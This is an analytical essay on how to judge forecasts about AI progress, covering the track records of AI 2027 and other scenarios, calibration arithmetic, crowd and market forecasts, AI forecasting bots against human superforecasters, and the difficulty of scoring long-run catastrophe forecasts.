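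*AI 2027* has AI becoming a superhuman coder in March 2027, while Lifland, one of its creators, had a median of 2030.

Details cause a similar problem. If a scenario contains 20 independent details and each has an 80% chance of being right, there is about a 1% chance that all of them are right, and on average four will be wrong. A few errors therefore don't show that the scenario was bad. But the writer should get full credit for the correct details only if they gave probabilities for them in advance.

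### The record of AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a prediction of $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind, with a best of 74.5% against a prediction of 85% by mid-2025.

The 65% depends on how they averaged the results. They grouped the predictions into categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule and which they considered less central. This counts in their favour, because they were grading their own work and could have made a respectable argument for a higher score.

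One prediction concerned the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. The graph the forecasters originally shared contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed and 1.04 times as fast as a corrected version showed. The first figure is fairer for judging what they told readers in 2025, while the second is more informative about the reasoning behind the forecast.

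Lifland and Kokotajlo later added a note that, with data up to July 2026, the overall figure was closer to 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised it again, to between 70% and 90%. Progress has sped up, but the team also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which had done badly. Dropping them makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but it makes the figure too high as a grade for the scenario.

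In the same update, the team began giving dates that assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow development, nobody will be able to say whether the dates were right.

The scenario was less accurate on politics and public opinion. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies together under central control by mid-2026, but Nardo notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. The team calls its forecast of public concern about AI its biggest error. The revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

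Outsiders have also graded the AI 2027 scenario. In April 2026, the *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Only four were behind, and the other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable. Excluding those 22 raises the success rate to 87%. Other forecasting records also depend on the grading rule, including that of the State of AI Report, which ends each annual edition with about ten predictions and grades them in the next.

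| Record | Stricter rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, own grading of pace | 58–66% (by category) | 75–84% (by prediction) |
| *AI 2027*, outside tracker | 51% (all 53 predictions) | 87% (31 with a clear status) |
| State of AI Report, 69 predictions | 48% (full hits) | 57% (half credit for partial hits) |

None of these percentages is enough on its own to judge whether a forecaster is good, because the same score, such as the State of AI Report's 48%, would be poor for safe predictions but excellent for surprising ones.

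### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

Kokotajlo became known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario he wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who missed the date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. This is high praise, but it comes from the blog of Scott Alexander, who helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*.

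*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the scenario more systematically, dividing its account of 2022 to 2024 into 35 claims. The yearly counts add up to 19 completely right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The share that was completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, as one would expect for predictions further ahead.

The evaluator also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (a prediction with no trend behind it), which stops people from earning high marks by predicting the obvious. All of Kokotajlo's plainly wrong claims had a difficulty of at least 3.

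The grading took only about an hour, though, and relied mainly on intuition. The evaluator changed several marks after consulting Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, so the grade wasn't fully independent. Some of the claims are also too vague to settle. The evaluator thought one of the worst predictions was that hype would fade in 2024 because chatbots had disappointed people, but a reader thought it was completely right.

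Most of the errors Kokotajlo identifies in his own forecasts are about society. Nardo quotes him as saying that he was "probably just wrong" about AI shifting people's political views, and that AI propaganda did not grow as much as he had feared. His scenario also had the internet splitting into separate ideological versions, which didn't happen.

Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and Kokotajlo's scenario attracted attention because it held up, so some of its success may be luck. *AI 2027* is a better test of his forecasting, because people were already watching him when he published it. It predicted somewhat faster progress overall than occurred, but Todd still counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

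### Todd's review of his own forecasts

In a March 2025 article, Todd described where AI would be by the end of 2026 if trends continued. He now counts about three of those statements as on track and three or four as too slow. He also made formal forecasts as a LEAP panellist from August 2025. Of the five he tallies, three were within his stated ranges and two were much too low.

LEAP normally asks for a range that should contain the answer half the time. If Todd used that range throughout, three out of five is about what a well-calibrated forecaster would get. But five forecasts are too few to show that he is well calibrated, and since both misses were in the same direction, he may have expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

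His review also appears to misdate his FrontierMath forecast. He gives it as 32% for the end of 2026, but LEAP asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so it was probably for 2025. The date matters because the score had reached 94% by September 2026. His forecast was more than 60 points too low if it was for 2026, but only nine points too low if it was for 2025.

Forecasters don't always grade themselves favorably. Todd calls his 7% estimate of the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 "woefully off", even though the question will almost certainly resolve No and he will receive an excellent score.

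### Detecting overconfidence before the outcome

A grader can sometimes show that a group is overconfident before any of its questions resolve. In late 2024 Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many of the questions, readers had to give a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer. On a question about how an AI system would rank in a programming contest, Carlini (2025) found that at most half of the ranges could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be.

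The reasoning is simple. Suppose five people give these ranges for the percentage of human contestants that AI will beat:

| Person | Range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0–30% |
| 2 | 20–50% |
| 3 | 60–80% |
| 4 | 70–95% |
| 5 | 90–100% |

No value lies in more than two of the ranges, so at most 40% of them can contain the true value. If the ranges were as reliable as these people claimed, about 90% would contain it. Each person could have made sure of including it by answering "0–100%".

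Carlini saw the same pattern throughout his questions, both among people who expected rapid change and among those who thought AI was a fad. His test can't identify the individuals at fault, since one or two of the five may have a sensible range. It also doesn't measure knowledge of AI, because a person who always answers "0–100%" passes. His respondents seem to have been much more overconfident than those in the AI Digest survey, although that survey asked for 80% ranges and covered only about the next year.

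Carlini had not resolved any of the questions when he published this analysis. He also admitted he couldn't remember one of his own answers, which is a good reason to record forecasts when they are made.

### Company leaders and sceptics

Leaders of AI companies know about unreleased models, but they also benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. Todd finds that their forecasts were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Company leaders appear to do much worse in the AI Forecast Ledger, where they made three of the four predictions that missed, but this is partly because the ledger scores each forecast as either a hit or a miss.

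Vague wording makes some of these verdicts debatable. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He didn't specify whose code or how to measure it. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the claim as false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. That reading is reasonable, but a grader who counted lines at one AI company might have reached a different verdict.

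Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. Grading that forecast as simply right or wrong ignores the "probably". If he meant 70%, his Brier score for the miss is 0.49, which is bad but about half the score of 1 he would have received for being certain. In 2025 he said superintelligence might come that year and would come the next year "for sure". That is a second forecast with a later deadline, and a grader should count both.

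Sceptics can also look more or less reliable than they are, depending on which claims a grader picks. Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI methods, correctly predicted that no AI system would manage more than four of a set of agreed tasks by the end of 2025. But when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon produce world-class mathematicians, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved a Millennium problem and hundreds of other open problems.

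Most of the forecasts about 2025 in the yearly collection were too optimistic, though bold claims are probably over-represented there, as they are in the Ledger. A hit-or-miss rule favours sceptics, because most ambitious things don't happen by a given deadline. For example, someone who predicts every year that AI won't solve a Millennium problem will be right every year until AI solves one, which is the year when a correct forecast matters most.

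## Testing the chosen few against crowds, trend lines and AI systems

Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars to hire and takes weeks to answer. A trend line costs almost nothing, many crowd forecasts are free to look up, and an AI system can research a question within an hour. The team is worth paying for only if it is more accurate than these alternatives or can answer questions they can't.

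### Trend lines

The simplest forecasting rule is that nothing will change, and the next simplest is that the recent trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute compared both rules with the people in the XPT, its 2022 tournament, on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Individual superforecasters and domain experts did not beat either rule. The median participant still outscored a sample of educated members of the public by 1.82 standard deviations, the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

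Many of the questions suited the rules because they asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly. Suppose ten unrelated disasters each have a 3% chance of happening. The no-change rule assigns each a 0% chance, while a forecaster correctly assigns each 3%. There is a 74% chance that none happens, and then the rule scores better on every question.

On slow-moving figures, most adjustments to the trend make the forecast less accurate. Suppose the trend points to t, the forecaster predicts t + d, and the result is t + g. The forecaster's squared error is (d − g)² and the trend line's is g², so the forecaster is more accurate only if d lies between 0 and 2g. For example, if the trend points to 50 and the result is 52, forecasts of 51 and 53 are more accurate than the trend, but 49 and 55 are less accurate. When a figure stays close to its trend, g is small, so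 forecasters easily overshoot.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. If individual scores follow a bell curve, that puts it ahead of about five in six participants. The median cancels adjustments in opposite directions and keeps those that most people share, so it overshoots less. Even so, the institute found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend. Combining forecasts still helped far more than choosing between types of forecaster, since the best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

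These results pool AI with subjects such as nuclear weapons and carbon capture. AI benchmark scores have risen quickly, so a rule that predicts no change would do very badly on them, but a trend line can be hard for forecasters to beat. On FrontierMath, even a straight line through the early scores came closer to the actual result than LEAP's experts did. Using a trend line still takes some judgment, because someone has to choose how to extend it before the result is known, and reasonable methods can give very different forecasts.

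### The Metaculus crowd

In an earlier analysis, Metaculus' community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, barely better than the 0.25 anyone would get by always saying 50%. Metaculus replied that the analysis covered only a small subset of its AI questions, and that the score on all 64 resolved yes/no questions was 0.207.

Both figures can be correct, and chance could produce a gap of about this size. Someone who rightly gives an event a 29% chance will score 0.08 if it doesn't happen and 0.50 if it does, so scores vary a lot from one question to the next. The average over 64 independent questions of this kind has a standard error of about 0.024, and the error would be larger for a smaller subset.

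Metaculus also published results for 88 numeric AI questions, which it scored with a version of the CRPS that runs from 0 to 1. Lower scores are better in both columns:

| Forecast | Yes/no questions (Brier) | Numeric questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.250 | 0.172 |
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |

The Metaculus Prediction is a second combined forecast that gives more weight to people with better records and pushes the result away from the middle. The plain community prediction had 17% less error than the uninformed forecast on yes/no questions and 44% less on numeric ones. The community prediction therefore contained real information, but the uninformed forecast is a very weak baseline because it spreads the probability evenly over a question's whole range. Judging by the XPT, a trend line would have been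 much harder to beat. The questions also ranged from hardware to export bans and company strategy, so a good average score doesn't guarantee good forecasts of what AI models will be able to do.

In a tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks of AI capabilities and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved clearly by June 2023. The crowd also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain that error. The errors cancelled out across the full set of questions, so the forecasts showed no overall bias in either direction.

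The overestimates were often large. If forecasts are well calibrated, four times as many results should fall between their 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th. In the tournament, more results fell below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th. Prieto points out that some of these misses may have little to do with AI. One computing question used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the top machines had no AI chips.

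Despite the prize money, the crowd only narrowly beat the uninformed forecast. It did better than that forecast on about 70% of the questions, but its average log score of 0.70 was far below the site's average for numeric questions. Long waits between a question's closing and its resolution don't seem to explain the lower score. Prieto found no link between wait length and score, although 69 questions may be too few to detect one.

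Metaculus's closest test of a selected group on AI at the time was a smaller series from late 2019 and early 2020. A mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on the numeric questions, with no sign of bias. This is encouraging for selection, but only 11 numeric questions in the series resolved, and the larger crowd answered different questions.

### A million market forecasts

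Prediction markets have a much longer record. For *The knowability of the future* (*PNAS*, 2026), a team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University collected 1,014,122 resolved forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts covered 12 subjects over ten years. On average, events happened about as often as the platforms' probabilities implied.

According to *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), from the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, the forecasts were well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They then became more accurate, mainly by better separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't. The report lists some exceptions to the good calibration, where the platforms overestimated the probability of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated it for events in elections.

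The result for technology is compatible with the record of underestimating AI, because technology is a much wider category. Many technology questions probably ask whether a company will launch something by a deadline. Companies are often late, so people who expect them to be on time guess too high. Forecasts of the best score on a benchmark can instead be too low, as they were in the Open Philanthropy tournament. Lowering every technology forecast to correct for the bias would make those benchmark forecasts worse.

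*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) also warns against taking market prices at face value. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the size of the error depended on the subject and the time left, and political prices were often too close to 50%. A reader with thousands of resolved political contracts can calculate a correction. There are fewer AI questions, and forecasts on them tend to be wrong together, so a correction based on last year's results might mostly reflect how fast AI progressed that year.

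Gilead's team compared forecasts with outcomes but not with a selected group's forecasts. Good calibration over a million questions makes markets a respectable free source, but superforecasters might still have improved the forecasts.

### AI systems against Metaculus' Pros

The most direct comparison between selected people and AI systems is Metaculus' FutureEval series, in which its Pro Forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions. Metaculus combines the forecasts within each team and scores the teams head to head. A negative score means that the Pros did better:

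| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | About −6.5 to 6.0 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a p-value of 0.935. That implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and the approximate interval in the table, so the Pros may have been anywhere from about six points better than the bots that season to six points worse. The bots didn't catch up steadily, since they did worst in the season just before the gap nearly closed.

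Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots were ahead by 3.5 points on 21 numeric questions and behind by 2.5 on 63 yes/no questions. These samples are too small to show that bots are better with numbers, though that would be plausible, since they can process a lot of data quickly.

Individual Pros still did well against individual bots. In summer 2026 they took the first four places on a combined leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Someone choosing a single forecaster might still prefer a top Pro, but the case for a team of Pros over a team of bots has become weak for short-run questions.

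Open competitions support the same conclusion. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, partway through the summer Cup. De Neufville has worked with Preseen, so he has an interest in the result, but a year earlier he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people. He compares the Cup to an exhibition match. It has only about fifty questions a season, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander) concludes that people and machines are statistically tied.

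### The dispute over ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The institute tested whether the superforecasters' lead could be due to chance. The p-values were 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. P-values this high mean that the test found no clear difference between the systems and the superforecasters, but they don't prove that the two groups are equally good. The last three results would also fit a modest human lead.

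Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Because these questions often concern one-off events, the institute considers them a better test of judgment than the questions its software generates from statistical series. In preliminary results, 17 AI entries already ranked above the superforecasters on the statistical questions.

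Good Judgment disputes the finding, mainly because the human forecasts still date from July 2024. The institute that runs ForecastBench accepts that its statistical adjustment for the different questions becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. FutureEval does not have this problem because Pros answer new questions every season, and the gap has almost disappeared there too. The objection therefore weakens ForecastBench as evidence more than it weakens the general claim that AI has caught up.

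The company's complaint about the lack of teamwork and updating is harder to answer. FutureEval doesn't test the value of updating either, because it mainly uses spot scores. A team that follows a question for months might still beat an AI system, but the system can also update every day at little cost.

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Two of the institute's examples of market questions were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can research these in databases of sports results or temperatures, where machines have an advantage, whereas clients tend to ask about new situations with little data. This is a fair limit on what ForecastBench shows. It matters more for some AI questions than for others, because some are about benchmark scores with a clear trend and others are about events without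 precedent.

AI systems may also just repeat market prices. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no worse than the market but relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market gave it a little over 90%. The superforecasters were right, but a forecast of 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064. The company also claims that its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be much stronger evidence if an outside group confirmed it.

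In an earlier reply, Good Judgment quoted a forecaster who pointed out that if enough AI systems try, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. This is a good reason to distrust any single entry at the top of ForecastBench. The problem matters less for FutureEval, where Metaculus uses one set of questions to choose its bot team and another to test it.

### AI systems on questions about AI

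So far there is no good evidence that AI systems forecast AI better than people do. AI was one of 17 categories in the spring 2026 FutureEval, and Metaculus published no separate score for it. The comparison with Pros used only 99 questions, so few can have been about AI. ForecastBench's finding of parity also combines all subjects.

The limited evidence suggests that AI systems, like people, underestimate AI progress. Alexander counts them among the top forecasters who have kept doing so, and they shared the low forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. They evidently make this error even though they match superforecasters on elections and oil prices.

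One likely cause is that AI systems learn the same habits. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus says that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for most questions but not for forecasting benchmark scores. De Neufville thinks the great advantage of AI systems is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on historical rates and detailed analysis. But historical rates of human discovery were a poor guide to when AI would solve a famous mathematics problem. A system that starts from market prices will also repeat any error in them. Researchers could cheaply test whether the prompt contributes to the problem by running the same model on new AI questions with and without the sentence about the status quo.

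One clear advantage of AI systems is that they can look up the latest scores before every forecast and update the forecast whenever a company releases a new model. Some of LEAP's forecasts were too low partly because the starting figures were months old.

Selected forecasters probably keep an advantage over AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely an AI accident would be if a government adopted a certain safety rule. These questions matter a great deal to policymakers. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to a year later expected the systems to improve steadily but thought they were still behind top superforecasters.

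### A few forecasters or many

Since people and machines can share an error, it matters how much a bigger group helps. Suppose each of k forecasters makes errors with variance v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of the error in their average forecast is

v[(1 − r)/k + r]

The term with k comes from individual errors and shrinks as the group grows. The other term, rv, comes from errors that everyone shares, and adding forecasters does not remove it.

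| Forecasters | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00v | 1.00v | 1.00v |
| 5 | 0.36v | 0.68v | 0.92v |
| 10 | 0.28v | 0.64v | 0.91v |
| 50 | 0.22v | 0.61v | 0.90v |
| No limit | 0.20v | 0.60v | 0.90v |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five forecasts leaves an error variance of 0.68v and averaging fifty leaves 0.61v, so adding 45 people removes only about a tenth of the remaining variance. If all fifty expect AI progress to slow down and it doesn't, they will be wrong in the same direction.

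Correlated errors favor small groups of good forecasters. At a correlation of 0.6, five selected people match fifty unselected ones if their individual error variance is 11% lower. At 0.2, it would have to be 40% lower. But selection can make a group more alike. If it raised the correlation among the five from 0.6 to 0.7, their variance would have to be 20% lower to match the fifty.

The evidence broadly agrees with the formula. Each question in the Open Philanthropy tournament had 25 to 100 forecasters, and Prieto found no link between their number and the accuracy of their combined forecast. In the spring 2026 FutureEval, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because each new member was weaker than the last. Wilson reports that in summer the top ten bots scored −0.3 and all 274 together scored −12.1.

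It is better to add a forecaster who makes different mistakes from the others. The developer of the best open-source bot in the spring tournament included xAI's Grok among its models for this reason. Similarly, a second superforecaster with the same training may add less than a slightly less accurate machine-learning engineer.

### Equal or unequal weights

Giving more weight to people with better records has had mixed results on AI questions. Metaculus' weighted prediction beat the plain community prediction on yes/no questions but was slightly worse on numeric ones. The gap on numeric questions is larger by log score, where the weighted prediction scored 0.84 against the community's 0.97 (higher is better). Mühlbacher's explanation is that the crowd was already overconfident on its worst AI questions, and that the weighted prediction made this worse by adjusting forecasts away from the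 middle.

That adjustment, called extremising, assumes that forecasters have different evidence. If five people each say 70% for different reasons, the true chance is probably higher than 70%, but not if they all read the same article. One way to extremise is to multiply the log odds by a constant such as 1.5, which turns 70% into 78%. It also turns 25%, the average probability that XPT experts gave to the MMLU result, into 16%. The result did happen, so extremising would have worsened the Brier score from 0.56 to 0.70 if the forecast is treated as a yes/no question. Extremising and performance weights gave the Good Judgment Project its largest gain on geopolitical questions, but they are riskier when forecasters all lean the same way.

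Unequal weights can also reward luck. Suppose two forecasters are equally good, each with error variance v, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. If they are weighted equally, their combined forecast has an error variance of 0.80v. If one of them had a lucky year and gets 80% of the weight, the variance rises to 0.87v. A lead on 40 related AI questions is mostly luck, so forecasters shouldn't get much extra weight for it. It is safer to use long general records to decide who joins the group and then weight its members equally.

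### Mixing people with a trend line

The same arithmetic shows what a trend line can add. Suppose the superforecasters' median, the AI experts' median and a trend line all have an error variance of 1. Suppose also that the two human groups' errors have a correlation of 0.8, because they read much the same evidence, and that the trend line's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each group's.

| Mix | Error variance |
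|---|---|
| Superforecasters alone | 1.00 |
| Superforecasters and experts, half each | 0.90 |
| All three, one-third each | 0.64 |
| A quarter for each human group, half for the trend line | 0.63 |

Adding the experts helps a little, and adding the trend line helps a lot, even if it is less accurate than the people. If its error variance were 1.5 instead of 1, the equally weighted average of the three would still have a variance of 0.73. These correlations are only illustrative, but experts and superforecasters have given similar answers to most of LEAP's questions, so it makes sense to count them as little more than one source.

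FrontierMath provides a real example. LEAP's superforecasters gave similar forecasts to its experts, so the calculation uses the experts' figure for both groups and gives the trend line half the weight:

| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and experts | 31% | 55% |
| Straight trend line | 34% | 77% |
| Mix | 32.5% | 66% |
| Best score | 40.7% | 94% by September 2026 |

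The average of the human forecasts and the trend line was more accurate than the human forecasts but less accurate than the trend line, and all three were too low. For 2027, the average is already 28 points too low, compared with 39 for the human forecasts and 17 for the trend line. Averaging reduced the error in the human forecasts but couldn't eliminate it, because the trend line was also too low.

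One benchmark in a period of fast progress is too little evidence to justify dropping the human forecasters. The same straight line passes 100% in early 2029, an impossible score, and it can't account for a new training method or a shortage of chips. Anyone who averages the forecasts should also look at them separately, because a 66% average of 55% and 77% hides a disagreement about whether progress will slow down.

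## Judging forecasts about slow or rare events

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. Eleven were "concerned" domain experts and eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nobody could confirm a collapse that long in time to score the forecasters.

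### Why waiting doesn't help

If a risk is the same every year, the chance of at least one event in T years is

Chance over T years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^T

A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, for example, compounds to 63.4% over a century, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Working backwards, a 20% risk between 2023 and 2100 is about 0.29% a year, and a 0.12% risk is about 0.0016% a year. Both groups should therefore expect the next decade to be quiet, and a quiet decade says little about which of them is right:

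| Years without a catastrophe | Chance of this if the risk is 20% | Chance of this if the risk is 0.12% | Ratio | Belief in the lower figure, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.1% | 99.98% | 1.03 | 50.7% |
| 27 (to 2050) | 92.5% | 99.96% | 1.08 | 51.9% |
| 77 (to 2100) | 80% | 99.88% | 1.25 | 55.5% |

The risk may not be constant. If the concerned group thinks all the danger falls in the 2030s, a decade without a catastrophe would be stronger evidence against its forecast, but the likelihood ratio still couldn't exceed 1.25. At a constant risk of 0.29% a year, it would take more than 1,000 years without a catastrophe to reject the group's figure at the usual 5% level. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by 167 to 1, but people might not survive to use that evidence.

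Pooling many rare events helps only if the forecasts are far apart. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a set of independent disasters a 20% chance and another gives each 0.12%. If none happens, 14 disasters are enough to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1. If the forecasts are 1% and 0.1%, the same ratio requires about 330 disasters.

A good score for dismissing a rare event can also depend on luck. In 1997 Tetlock asked 34 forecasters how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average of 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists have the better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If someone had used one before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues warn that top forecasters will always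 lose their lead when a disaster happens that they had rated less likely than others did.

One recommendation is to use the log score for questions about slow or rare events, because it penalises a confident miss much more heavily than the Brier score does. This gives forecasters a stronger reason not to round small risks down to zero, but it doesn't make years without an event any more informative.

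### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

If people who forecast well over two or three years also tended to agree about 2100, their shared view would deserve extra weight. The XPT was partly designed to find out. Its participants differed widely about the risks by 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

| Median forecast for 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
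|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute compared these views with participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold distinctive views on the long-run risks.

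With so few questions, the test could have missed a real link. Random error in the accuracy scores pulls any correlation towards zero:

Expected measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Using the earlier illustrative figures for skill and luck, scores on 38 independent questions have a reliability of about 0.40. A true correlation of 0.24 would then show up as about 0.15, which is roughly the margin of error with 169 participants. If the 38 questions gave only as much information as ten independent ones, the reliability would be about 0.15, and even a true correlation of 0.39 could easily be missed. A very strong correlation, such as 0.6, would probably have shown up in either case.

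The overall score could also hide a link between accuracy on AI questions and concern about AI's dangers, because only some of the 38 questions were about AI. Others covered topics such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did to the AI results that occurred, and they also see more danger from AI. However, a handful of related benchmark results is too little evidence to establish a link.

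Even a strong correlation would need interpreting. Forecasters can predict a benchmark score mostly from a sense of how fast AI is improving. To predict extinction, they also need a view on whether advanced AI would turn against people and whether people could stop it, and benchmark scores don't test that view.

Some forecasters with good records are more worried than the typical superforecaster. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gave Metaculus, Peter Wildeford and the forecasting group Samotsvety as examples. The reader acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that community ties could explain the pattern.

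The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. A Yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a No would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

### How accuracy falls with time

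Most evidence about skilled forecasters covers questions that resolve within two years. Tetlock and colleagues have some of the few systematic results for longer periods, from questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Some were about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and others about which borders would change.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
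|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Increase in Brier score for each extra year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Extending forecasts from five years to 25 added about 0.04 to the Brier score on nuclear weapons and 0.10 on borders. Part of this increase would have happened even if forecasters had been just as skilled over 25 years, because more borders change in that time and rare events become harder to predict as they become more common.

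*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, avoids this problem by measuring the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case that changed than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 50%. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 97% over 25 years and the other forecasters 89%, and the specialists' advantage grew with the horizon. On borders, both groups scored at least 75% at every horizon.

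These results are impressive because the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They also beat a rule that gave every case the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. But the samples were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) declared themselves nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

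AI benchmark scores change much faster than borders, so skill at forecasting them may fade sooner. The study also gives no general reason to prefer specialists or generalists for long-range forecasts. Specialists did better on nuclear weapons, where the causes are fairly well understood, but not on borders. Nobody knows yet whether AI risk is more like nuclear weapons or borders.

The study suggests one check that can be made before any forecast resolves, which is to compare a person's forecasts over different periods. If risk stays constant, a 10% risk over five years compounds to 19% over ten and 41% over 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their longer-term forecasts by less than this. The nuclear specialists, who were also the most accurate on nuclear questions, came closest to the constant-risk figures.

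A grader could apply the same check to AI. Someone who gives a 10% chance of an AI disaster within five years and 12% within 25 is implying that, after five safe years, the risk over the next 20 would be only about 2%. That could be sensible if they expect the first few years of advanced AI to determine whether a disaster happens. If they can't give such a reason, they probably didn't think much about the second number.

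### People who predict other people's forecasts

The XPT also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, the method described earlier for scoring questions that nobody can resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. One interpretation is that they thought more carefully, so their lower estimates deserve more weight.

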